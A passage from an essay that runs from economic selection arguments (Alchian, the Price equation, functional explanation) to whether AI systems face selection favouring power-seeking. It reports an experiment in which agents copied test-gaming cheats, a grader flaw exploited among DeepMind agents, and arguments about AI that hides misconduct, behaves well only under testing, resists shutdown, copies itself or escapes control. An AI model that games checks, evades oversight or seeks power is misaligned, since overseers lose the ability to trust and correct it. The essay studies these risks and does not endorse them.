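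Alchian then reintroduces some intention. Managers copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and sometimes stumble on something better by copying it badly. In his analogy, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. As in Schmookler's parable, people spread the winning variants on purpose without needing to understand why those variants win.

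Alchian also warns against reading too much into success. He borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. By Alchian's figures, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would be playing after a thousand. So we can't treat a firm's survival for a century as evidence of skill, or of selection for anything the firm does, until we know how many firms started.

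### How a small advantage becomes dominance

Alchian's argument is about survival, but a firm can survive for centuries without becoming powerful. To explain power, we need to add that successful variants grow.

Suppose variant A grows by 5 per cent a round and variant B by 2 per cent, and A starts with 10 per cent of the total. After *t* rounds, A's share is

$$\frac{0.1\times1.05^{t}}{0.1\times1.05^{t}+0.9\times1.02^{t}}$$

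If A starts with 10 units and B with 90, the results are:

| Rounds | Size of A | Size of B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 1 | 10.5 | 91.8 | 10.26% |
| 50 | 115 | 242 | 32% |
| 100 | 1,315 | 652 | 67% |
| 200 | 172,926 | 4,724 | 97% |

A passes half of the total in round 76, although nobody in this calculation aims at dominance. B never shrinks, and after 200 rounds it is more than fifty times its original size. Its members might think they are doing well, although they have less than 3 per cent of the total. The outcome depends only on the starting shares and the growth rates, so a rule that reversed the growth rates would eventually reverse the outcome.

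Larger differences in fitness spread a trait much faster. In *Explaining Social Behavior*, Elster (2007) gives the example of a population in which 10 per cent of the animals forage so well that they leave ten surviving offspring each, while the others leave five. If offspring forage as their parents did, the better foragers make up about 18 per cent of the next generation. At the same rates, they would pass 99 per cent within ten generations.

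But selection explains the growth of power only if whatever is multiplying also gives whoever has it control over others. If A is a single parcel carrier, then after 200 rounds its managers can set prices for nearly the whole country. But if A is a habit, such as keeping depots close together, the same share of the market might be split among a thousand independent carriers, none of which can set prices.

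### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that describes changes like these for any trait in any population. It splits the change in the average value of a trait into two parts. One depends on how strongly the trait goes with fitness, and the other on how much the trait changes as it passes from one round to the next. In symbols,

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

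Here *z* is the trait value of one unit in the population, and *w* is that unit's fitness, the number of units it gives rise to in the next round. A bar marks an average. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if units with more of the trait tend to be fitter. In the last term, E is the average over all units, and Δ*z* is the difference between a unit's trait and the average trait of the units it gives rise to.

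We can check the equation on the first round of the example. Let *z* be 1 for each unit of A and 0 for each unit of B, so that the average of *z* is A's share. Average fitness is 0.1 × 1.05 + 0.9 × 1.02 = 1.023. The covariance is the average of *w* times *z*, which is 0.105, minus the product of their averages, which is 0.1023. The difference is 0.0027, and dividing it by 1.023 gives 0.0026. The last term is zero because A always gives rise to A, so A's share rises from 10 per cent to 10.26 per cent, as in the table.

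The last term, the transmission term, matters when copying is unreliable. Suppose 3 per cent of A's units lose the trait each round and turn into B, for example because the managers of new depots ignore the founder's habit. The transmission term is −0.0031, which outweighs the gain from selection, so A's share falls to 9.96 per cent even though A is still the fitter variant. If only 1 per cent of A's units lose the trait each round, A's share grows but levels off at 65 per cent. If more than about 2.9 per cent lose it each round, A's share falls towards zero.

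The Price equation holds for every population by arithmetic, so fitting it to a market doesn't show why some firms grew. The covariance between a trait and growth could come from luck, or the trait could merely accompany the one that caused the growth, as green color accompanied small size in the balls sorted by Sober's toy.

### When markets select for something else

The economist Milton Friedman went further than Alchian, thinking that natural selection supported the assumption that firms maximise profit, since those that did not would tend to fail. Sidney Winter objected in the 1960s that selection could have this effect only if firms kept their habits. If a carrier changes its policies every time it changes its managers, its growth will not spread the policies that produced it. In the Price equation, this is a problem with transmission.

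When competition is weak, for example because customers rarely compare prices, a wasteful carrier can stay in business for decades, and the covariance between good habits and growth will be close to zero. Jon Elster credits Richard Nelson and Winter with the most sophisticated version of the market argument, and notes that it doesn't support Friedman's conclusion. In his description, firms keep their routines as long as profits are satisfactory. When profits fall too low, they look for better routines, usually similar to the ones they have. Competition removes the firms that still fail, but this alone doesn't make the survivors as profitable as possible. However, if the survivors all reinvest a fixed share of their profits, those with better routines will grow faster, as A does.

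The arithmetic of A and B also assumes that growth rates stay the same for 200 rounds. Lawrence Blume and David Easley explain why they might not in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). In Nelson and Winter's model, where prices were fixed and all firms had the same technology, firms that maximised profit came to dominate. But when some firms grow, prices change, and the policy that was most profitable may no longer be so. Suppose A's success drives up the cost of land for depots, so that its growth rate falls by 0.6 percentage points for every 10 per cent of the market it gains. A's growth will slow to 2 per cent when it has 60 per cent of the market, and its share will stop rising. Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that an economy of this general kind may never stabilise, and that inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones.

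The most profitable policy may not give a firm the best chance of survival. Blume and Easley describe work by Dutta and Radner on firms whose owners decide how much of the earnings to withdraw. Owners who want the largest expected payments, with later payments given less weight, never leave more than a certain amount in the firm, so a run of losses eventually exceeds that amount and bankrupts it. A more cautious owner would earn less on average, but the firm would be more likely to last.

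### Whether markets reward accurate beliefs

Blume and Easley similarly ask whether investors who understand the world better than others will end up with the money.

Suppose two investors bet on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Ana knows this, while Ben thinks the coin is fair. They start with equal wealth, and on every toss each bets everything, split between heads and tails in proportion to how likely they think each is. They then divide the pot in proportion to what each bet on the side that came up. Each head multiplies Ana's wealth relative to Ben's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, Ana has about 7.5 times as much as Ben, or 88 per cent of the total.

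This is selection for accurate beliefs, and it works much like A's growth. Blume and Easley report that the result holds quite generally if people can trade claims on every possible event and are equally patient. Investors with wrong beliefs give up wealth in futures they think impossible, and one of those futures happens. An investor's attitude to risk doesn't affect whether they survive.

An investor with accurate beliefs who spends most of the winnings can end up poorer than a more patient investor with less accurate beliefs. If people can't trade claims on every event, even equal patience doesn't ensure that the investor with more accurate beliefs comes out ahead. For example, if optimists bid up the price of shares, investors who know the shares are overpriced may sensibly spend more now and save less, in which case the optimists eventually own nearly everything.

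These results weaken Friedman's conclusion more than they weaken the idea that wealth accumulates. In the example of the optimists, wealth still ends up with one kind of investor, but because of thrift rather than good judgement. The evidence against accumulation itself comes from cases in which a variant's advantage disappears as the variant grows.

### Explaining something by its effects

Selectional explanations seem to reverse cause and effect. If we say that a country has an army because armies protect countries, we explain the army by something it does after it exists. Social scientists call this a functional explanation, and they have disagreed for decades about when it is legitimate.

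Elster objects that causes come before their effects, so the benefits of an institution can explain it only through a feedback loop. A baby may at first cry only because it is in pain. If crying brings its parents, it may start to cry more often, and then the effect of earlier crying helps explain later crying. By contrast, anthropologists have suggested that blood feuds exist because they keep populations down. Even if feuds do have this effect, Elster says, it could be an accident, so somebody has to show how a smaller population leads people to keep feuding.

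Schmookler's parable meets this demand, at least in outline. Armies keep countries independent, and countries without armies disappear or acquire them, so the effects of armies help to explain why armies are common. Alchian's account of profits also supplies a loop. Elster accepts that market competition could in principle work this way, but doubts that it explains much today, because conditions now change faster than selection can eliminate inefficient firms. He thinks successful firms are more likely to be those that anticipate change, and that large corporations can use political influence to shape the conditions they compete in. Elster doesn't support his judgement about speed with measurements, but if he is right, much of the recent growth of large firms needs an intentional explanation.

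The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended Marx's use of functional explanations, thought Elster was asking for too much. Williams, Coskuner and colleagues (2004), in *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9*, a set of university seminar notes, quote Cohen's example of a giraffe. We can explain why a species has long necks by saying that they developed because they helped it feed. Cohen held that we can know this without knowing how the usefulness of long necks produced them. The evidence would come from similar cases. If armies exist because they protect countries, for instance, we should find more of them where neighbours are hostile than on remote islands.

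Elizabeth Holzer objects in the same notes that such comparisons may not separate causes from correlations. Perhaps rich countries can afford armies and also attract hostile neighbours, so that armies and hostile neighbours go together even if the need for protection never produced an army. Knowing the feedback loop would help to rule this out. Cohen may be right that we can have some evidence for a functional explanation before we know how it works, but the evidence is weaker until we know the loop.

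Harold Kincaid's review of *Explaining Social Behavior* makes two objections to Elster's position. The first is that social scientists often do find feedback loops, and that evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread, is full of them. Kincaid's *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* (2006) likewise holds that functional explanations are widespread in some of the best current social science. The second objection is that an explanation doesn't always need a mechanism, since people explain things every day without going into the quantum mechanics. This objection is less persuasive here. An explanation can leave out the physics of a cannon because nobody doubts that cannons work, but the dispute here is about whether a benefit feeds back to preserve an institution.

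The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a compromise in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (2000). He imagines a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts. The ball never touches the posts, so they do not explain why it started rolling or why it is still going straight. But they do explain why it would stay on course if something knocked it. In the same way, an institution's effects may explain its resilience even if they had no part in its history. Pettit calls this virtual selection, meaning selection that would begin if the institution came under threat.

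Golf clubs are one of Pettit's examples. Suppose they spread only because people enjoy hitting a ball, but they also help members make business contacts. If fees rose sharply, members would think about leaving, notice that they would lose those contacts, and stay. Another example is harsh criminal punishment. If reformers reduce the penalties for some crime, sooner or later someone will commit an outrageous offence of that kind. The newspapers will report it, the public will be furious, and politicians seeking re-election will promise to bring the harsh penalties back. This can happen even if the lighter penalties had reduced crime overall.

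Virtual selection could make power hard to dislodge. Suppose a parcel carrier became dominant by luck, and some customers now try a new rival. If their parcels take two days longer because the rival has fewer depots, most of them will go back. This explains why the carrier's dominance would survive a challenge, but to explain how power grows we still need actual selection, luck, or somebody's plan.

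Pettit's approach also doesn't justify every functional explanation. Some sociologists have argued that societies have unequal ranks because high rewards attract people to important but unpleasant jobs. Pettit points out that if the ranks began to disappear, everyone might notice that these jobs were going unfilled, but no individual could do much about it. The ranks would be resilient only if a government, or something like it, was inclined to restore them.

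## Whether AI systems are under such selection

If competition can fill a region with armed societies, it might also determine which AI systems become common. Companies already copy some AI models widely and retire others. Some researchers expect this selection to favour systems that gain power at people's expense, while others expect it to favour obedient systems, as dog breeding has favoured obedient dogs.

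### Hendrycks's argument

The main pessimistic argument is that of the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems differ from one another.
2. New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, adapt or imitate what already exists.
3. Some systems spread faster than others.
4. Selection of this kind tends to favour selfish behaviour.
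5. Competition between companies and between countries will be too intense for people to keep selfish systems from spreading.
6. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, and people will lose power to them.

Steps 1 to 3 are a version of Lewontin's conditions. Hendrycks expects many AI systems instead of a single dominant one, because armies, companies and private individuals want different things from a machine. He expects even models trained from scratch to resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse designs and data that worked before. Web browsers have already developed this way. Chrome gained users with features such as tabs and pop-up blocking while Internet Explorer lost users, and Microsoft built its next browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

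Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a thing spread its own information, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour doesn't require any intentions. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother will then mate again sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs equally would soon become rare. Animals also help their relatives, and partners who can return the favour, but Hendrycks doubts that either kind of help would extend to people once AI systems no longer needed them.

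Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents can do everything the first company's can, and can also break the law when it is profitable, so Hendrycks expects them to do better on the whole. Or suppose one system is easy to switch off, and a firm depends so heavily on another that switching it off would stop the business. The second system will probably last longer, even if it has no wish to. Power can also help a system spread, since an agent with more money and influence will often do its job better, and more firms will want it.

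People might try to prevent this, but step 5 implies that those who do will fall behind their competitors. A firm that checks each of its AI system's decisions will be slower than a rival that doesn't. After a year without mistakes, managers stop checking. Later they let the system spend money and hire staff. Hendrycks thinks that if AI systems eventually design their own successors, the original designers' intentions will soon stop mattering.

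Hendrycks offers this argument, which he calls "fitness convergence," in place of instrumental convergence. The two arguments can imply that different AI systems are dangerous. An AI system whose only goal was to make paperclips would have a reason to seize the world's metal, but Hendrycks thinks it would compete poorly against systems without such a narrow goal.

The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. Hendrycks writes that once the basic conditions hold, the only remaining question is how intense the selection is, but its direction is also in question. Lewontin's conditions can hold whether selection makes selfish behaviour more common or less common.

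### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen responded to Hendrycks in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. Cowen could not see why Hendrycks found the argument so forceful without a formal model, when biology and economics have many such models.

Cowen wanted any such model to include people's tendency to copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least at first, and most people don't want a ruthless assistant. Cowen also wanted it to include people's ability to reward AI systems for good results, as employers do with staff. If the systems did no useful work at all, people might stop investing in them.

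Even a very small model shows why this matters. Suppose a lawless sales agent would gain users 20 per cent faster each year than a lawful one if nobody ever caught it. Each year, however, some fraction *p* of its users discover what it has been doing and drop it. Relative to the lawful agent, its numbers then change each year by a factor of

$$1.2\,(1-p)$$

If 10 per cent of users find out each year, the lawless agent gains 8 per cent a year on the lawful one and eventually dominates, but if 20 per cent find out, it loses 4 per cent a year and dies out. The break-even point is about 17 per cent.

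These numbers are invented, but they show where the argument needs evidence. Whether selection favours lawbreaking depends on how much advantage it brings, how often people notice it, and how they respond. Hendrycks gives reasons to think that competition will make people less careful, but does not estimate any of these quantities.

### Selection by breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but deny that much follows from this. They draw on Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He compares populations along several dimensions, such as how accurately things get copied, whether small changes in a trait make small differences to fitness, and how far success depends on a thing's own characteristics rather than on accident.

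Some populations are clear cases of Darwinian evolution, with plenty of variation, accurate copying and gradual change. Others are marginal cases, such as empires, which grow at different rates without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses, which reproduce without varying.

Boudry and Friederich think AI development is far from the clear cases of such selection. Companies borrow ideas from each other, so a new model may have a dozen "parents" instead of one or two. Engineers can also replace a whole design at once. Most importantly, intelligent people choose which systems to keep, and they have some idea of what they want.

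Dogs show how much this last difference matters. Dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs leave more puppies than others, so all of Lewontin's conditions hold. But people have often killed dogs that attacked them, or kept those dogs from breeding. Many breeds are therefore meek and obedient, which is the opposite of what Hendrycks expects selection to produce.

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems have so far been fully domesticated, because people decide which systems to build, approve and release, and can try to weed out any that seem deceitful or domineering. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself and competing in the wild.

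On this view, Hendrycks's argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. AI systems clearly undergo it in the broad sense, which includes dog breeding, but the tendency towards selfishness belongs to a narrower sense, selection that nobody guides. Boudry and Friederich accept either sense, as long as it is used consistently. This is a good objection to step 4 as it stands. To repair the argument, Hendrycks would have to show that human selectors will end up favouring the traits that unguided selection favours.

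Domesticated animals aren't always safe, and Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated machines would be. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army might breed AI systems to kill. If those systems became powerful and dangerous, the explanation would begin with what the army wanted.

### Whether competing breeders can choose docility

Hendrycks can answer that AI companies choose which traits to keep, as breeders do, but under pressure from competitors. A company might prefer a cautious system but sell a reckless one because its rivals are about to do the same.

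Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has not always made technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it, and an accident can ruin a company. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the airline's security failures came to light, which led to large settlements and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, although critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode standards.

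They admit that AI differs from these technologies in two ways. It has so many uses that regulators can't list everything that might go wrong, and even its designers don't fully understand how it works. But breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genes. Their ignorance made breeding riskier, and potato growers accidentally produced some poisonous varieties, but breeders were still guiding the selection.

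Everyone can tell when an aeroplane has crashed, but someone who buys an AI system may never learn that it invented a figure or skipped a check, so the comparison with airlines is less reassuring than it looks. Breeders can select only for what they can observe. In Sober's terms, a company that wants honesty may get selection for seeming honest, and honest systems will spread only to the extent that the systems that seem honest are honest. Hendrycks similarly argues that training that relies on human judgement rewards a system for agreeing with people when they are wrong.

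Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish system could deliberately pretend to be docile so that breeders keep it, if it understood how people were selecting it. They object that such a system must already be selfish, so the pretence can't explain where its selfishness came from. That is right about deliberate pretence, but a system can also mislead people without a plan, because developers kept the versions whose answers they liked. However, this process most obviously produces flattery, and a system that flatters people does not necessarily seek power.

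Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing for computers and money with nobody in control, selection could well make them selfish and dangerous.

### What developers select

Eric Drexler reached a similar view by asking what gets selected. In *The Resource Frame* (AI Prospects, revised January 2026), he argues that people imagine AI systems as creatures because every intelligent thing they have met was a creature.

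An animal must survive long enough to breed in order to contribute to the next generation, so natural selection favors self-preservation. AI developers, by contrast, adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors on training tasks. They also keep the designs, data and training procedures that produce useful models. Developers do neither of these things to help a particular system survive.

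Training also uses failure differently from natural selection. A training run passes through many poor versions of a model, and each helps show how to adjust the model's parameters next. A useful idea can also pass from one company's system to another's through a published paper, whereas bats cannot acquire the wings of birds. A model can sit unused for a month and then answer a question as well as before, which no animal could do.

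Francis Heylighen draws the same contrast in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). Living things must constantly rebuild themselves to stay alive, so evolution has given them drives that help them do so, whereas language models produce text for people and take their goals from users' requests.

Drexler still sees risks from AI. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who want to survive and gain power, and they may imitate those people in some situations. He worries more about systems that please people too well. Social media companies designed their products to hold attention, and Drexler thinks the products succeeded but caused addiction and polarisation.

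His argument works well against the idea that any product of selection must want to survive. It has less force against Hendrycks's example of a system that people depend on too much to switch off. A firm might keep an old payroll program for twenty years because nobody dares to replace it. The program wants nothing, and its programmers never selected it for survival, but it has outlasted better programs because it is so hard to remove. Selection among finished products can favour those that are hard to remove even if training does not. Whether training can favour systems that care about being selected is a separate question.

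### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) about "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, ways of learning and conditions of use can evolve. The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes breeder selection, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem selection, in which the criteria arise from an open environment and people gradually lose control.

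The program Tierra is a contained example of ecosystem selection. Small programs inside it copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and no one specifies what counts as success. Parasites evolved in it, followed by parasites of the parasites. None of these programs was intelligent, which supports the biologists' view that evolving AI could be harmful long before it matched human abilities. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, makes the same point with the rabies virus, which manipulates animals far more complex than itself.

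Müller and colleagues think breeder selection can also go wrong. When farmers bred cows for milk or maize for bigger cobs, these traits had no effect on the farmers' control over them. But AI developers are selecting for cognitive ability, and people control other species largely because they are cleverer. Each success may therefore make the next generation of AI systems harder to control.

They add that imperfect attempts to control an evolving population favour whatever escapes. Suppose there are a million unwanted copies of a program, and 1,000 of them are hard to detect. A clean-up removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the hard-to-detect ones, whose share of the total rises from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent. After a second clean-up, their share is 71 per cent. Only about 350 copies remain, but if they multiply, most of the new population will be hard to detect.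 Antibiotics produce resistant bacteria in the same way.

Boudry answered in a PNAS commentary condensed from Boudry's essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. The essay accepts the distinction between selection by breeders and selection in ecosystems, and argues that AI is still firmly in the first category. Müller and colleagues had pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves, as a step towards an ecosystem. But people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring.

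Müller and colleagues had also objected that nobody centrally controls AI models that anyone may copy and modify. Users, hobbyists and criminals all select for different things. Boudry compares this to the history of dogs and crops, in which thousands of breeders made their own choices. Because these preferences differ so much, AI systems are less likely to all develop in the same direction. Some people will breed harmful systems, as tobacco companies designed addictive cigarettes, but the harm will come from human purposes.

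The essay points out that chess programs have become far better than any person without becoming harder to control. This example doesn't settle much about the link between ability and control, because a chess program can only choose moves, so its skill gives it no way around a restriction. An agent that is good at managing computers might find one. Breeding for ability gives such a system better means of escape, but it selects for an inclination to escape only if the systems that get away leave more copies than those that stay. The biologists' argument is therefore stronger as a warning about what would happen after people lost control than as an explanation of why they would lose it.

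*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), published on 2 July, argues that when the possible harm includes the collapse of society, people should take precautions before the evidence is complete. It also argues that testers can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, and may therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures. It notes reports that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation. It doesn't regard this copying as a product of evolution, but argues that it could make ecosystem selection possible.

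Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responded that precaution can also do harm, as when countries avoided nuclear power and people died from air pollution. Boudry also says that breeders have nearly always judged animals by behaviour and appearance. That is true, but the reply was about rare failures, and a long record of breeding dogs is little evidence of how often a very capable machine will fail in a situation nobody tested.

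The same essay argues that a deployed language model can't really deceive anyone, because its future copying doesn't depend on whether the deception works. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* says that companies respond to deceptive models by retraining them, which is hard to reconcile with this argument. If they do, deception affects which models survive, since models whose deception is noticed do worse and those whose deception goes unnoticed may not.

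By the end of the exchange, the two sides differed mainly about how close the danger is. Both think ecosystem selection of AI would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Boudry expects some systems to go feral eventually but thinks defenders would contain them, as they have contained computer viruses for decades. Rana and Singh (2026) complained in a separate letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, that nobody had said how to measure when a system has become evolvable enough to need special controls. Without such a measure, it is hard to say what would show either side to be wrong about the timing.

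### An experiment on cheating

Most of this debate relies on analogies with animals and other technologies. Experiments in which AI agents could see each other's work provide some more direct evidence. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Each agent was a running copy of a language model that could read and write files. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task properly.

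Vaid asked the agents to write programs that would pass a set of tests, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid also told the agents not to use tricks to get past the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent might write a program that gave the wrong answer whenever that test came up.

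In many of the experiments, agents could open a record of what their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record usually showed whether an automatic check had accepted each program. These are some of the results for the model Vaid used most, gpt-5.6-luna:

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
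| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The figures come from several experiments with different baseline rates of cheating. In one of the later experiments, 44 per cent of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, and 96 per cent cheated when it contained one. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

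To test how far cheating would spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest programs of six neighbours, without labels. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest work. On the first problem, where the planted honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Across the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for agents without one.

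The habit did not always last. Among agents that moved to a second problem in the same conversation with an empty record, 70 per cent cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32 per cent if they had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

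Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating can also start without being planted. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. After they had solved 37 correctly, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. DeepMind reported that some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure.

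### Copying without survival

Whether cheating spread by selection in Vaid's experiments depends on what we count as the variants. If they are ways of writing the program, some were honest and others dishonest, and agents passed them on by reading each other's work. Agents copied cheats more often when the record showed that the automatic check had accepted them. In one comparison, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 per cent to 68 per cent. Agents therefore copied one way of writing the program more than another, and the check was part of the selection environment.

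If the variants are the agents or the models behind them, there was no selection. Vaid used models with fixed parameters and decided in advance how many agents would take part. Agents didn't disappear when their programs failed or multiply when their programs passed, so no model became more common by cheating.

Some agents also cheated without an example to copy. The record began with a sentence explaining that programs passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When Vaid showed this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents given an empty record without the sentence. The agents often wrote that acceptance made the approach seem permitted, which would be an intentional explanation if their written reasoning reflected the real cause. Vaid notes that it may not, and that a cheat in the record also showed agents how to pass a test that every correct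 program had failed.

A company could easily turn this into selection among agents by keeping and copying only those whose programs passed. On Vaid's problems, it would discard every agent that had solved the problem correctly or reported the faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 would do badly under this rule and very well under one that rewarded agents for reporting faults. People would control reproduction in both cases, but their good intentions would not help much if the test was bad.

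### Which conditions hold, and who controls reproduction

Today's AI systems differ from one another. They also resemble their predecessors, because developers reuse old designs and data or adapt existing models. Some spread much more than others because users and companies prefer them. *The Selfish Machine*, a forum post that presents Boudry and Friederich's argument for a wider audience, accepts that current models meet all three conditions.

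Heredity is the least certain of the three conditions. Hendrycks asks only that new systems resemble earlier ones. Lewontin's stricter principle requires that the successors of successful systems tend to be successful themselves. That is plausible for a popular series of models from one company, but inheritance is harder to trace when rivals copy whatever made the series popular.

People still control nearly all reproduction of AI systems. For many models that control belongs to the company that owns them, while for models anyone can download it is spread across many people who need not agree. This is breeder selection with many breeders. Even Müller and colleagues say only that ecosystem selection may be close, not that it describes AI today.

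AI systems are under selection in Lewontin's sense, but nobody in this debate has measured whether this selection favours systems that seek power. Being common also doesn't by itself give a system power. A million copies of a model, each doing what its own user asks, would amount to a power only if they acted together or if one owner directed them all.

Human control could also end without selection becoming blind. Boudry and Friederich expect that if AI systems took over the design of their successors, the systems would plan the work as human engineers do. The traits of the next generation would then depend on what the designing systems were trying to achieve and how they came to have that aim.

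## The case that selection produces agents that seek power

Training is one way an AI system could acquire a goal. When developers adjust a model's parameters to raise its score, they strengthen whatever in the model led to high scores, which might include a goal. Selection would then explain why the system has the goal, and the goal would explain the system's later behavior, such as seeking power.

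### Christiano's influence-seeking patterns

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described this possibility in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Training in effect searches through a huge number of ways a model could work and settles on ones that score well. Some of these might combine a good understanding of the world with a desire for influence over it. Such a model would do its tasks well to gain influence, much as an ambitious new employee works hard to win promotion. Training would then strengthen the computations behind this desire, which Christiano calls influence-seeking patterns.

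Hendrycks's argument is about competition between whole AI systems. Christiano's could apply even if only one AI system existed, because the competing variants are computations inside it. These computations spread because they perform well, but once they have spread, the system acts on a goal of gaining influence. It does good work as long as that is the best way to gain it, and may stop when it finds a better way.

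Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce such patterns. One reason for concern is instrumental convergence. A great many goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, while far fewer would lead it to do exactly what the developers intended. Another reason is that influence-seeking is hard to remove. Developers can test for it and train against it, but a system that recognises the test can behave well until the test is over, so testing works only while the testers understand the system better than it understands them.

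However, a model that simply wanted to do its tasks would also score well. The argument therefore depends on which of the many patterns that score well training is most likely to produce.

### From rewards to motives

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) try to answer that question in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. Their model starts with cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI system that affect its actions. For example, a cleaning robot might have one that makes it reach for any rubbish near the centre of its camera's view.

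A pattern's influence is how much the system's actions depend on it. We could roughly measure this by disabling the pattern and seeing how much the probabilities of different actions change. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a reward, and training makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. If a robot earns rewards for picking up rubbish, training strengthens the computation that led it to do so. Mallen and Shlegeris use "select" to mean increasing a pattern's influence.

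Some patterns lead the system to choose actions it expects to bring about a particular result. Mallen and Shlegeris call these patterns motivations. A motivation can be as grand as wanting to be rich in twenty years or as small as wanting every opening bracket in a program to be closed. The word describes how the system behaves and does not imply that it has feelings.

To predict which motivations will gain influence, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a graph of causes and effects. Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a second AI system that rates its work. In simplified form, the graph looks like this:

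code the agent writes → tests passed and rating → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power → whatever the agent could do with that power

Deployment here means the time when people put the system to real work. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a possible motivation and find its place on the graph.
2. Work out what an agent with that motivation would do during training.
3. Follow the arrows from those actions to see how much influence the motivation would gain.

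Suppose the agent faces ten tests, one of which wrongly expects an incorrect answer, and the reward model gives up to five points for how good the code looks. Four motivations might then earn these rewards:

| What the agent wants | Tests passed | Rating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| To write correct code | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| To pass every test | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| To get a high reward | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| To have power in twenty years | 10 | 5 | 15 |

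The numbers are invented, but they show why a flawed reward works against the motivation the developers intended. The agent that wants power does as well as the one that wants reward, because it expects that a high reward will get it deployed and that deployment will bring it power.

An agent does not have to want reward, or even know about it, to benefit from this process. If some result usually accompanies selection, an agent that pursues that result will usually do things that get it selected. Suppose the training software copies each reward into a log file, and an agent wants the number in the log to be high. Its best plan may be to pass the tests, which raises both the logged number and the reward that training uses. But if the agent learns to edit the log, it can get what it wants without earning any reward, and its motivation stops helping it gain influence. The fitness of a motivation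 can therefore depend on what the agent can do.

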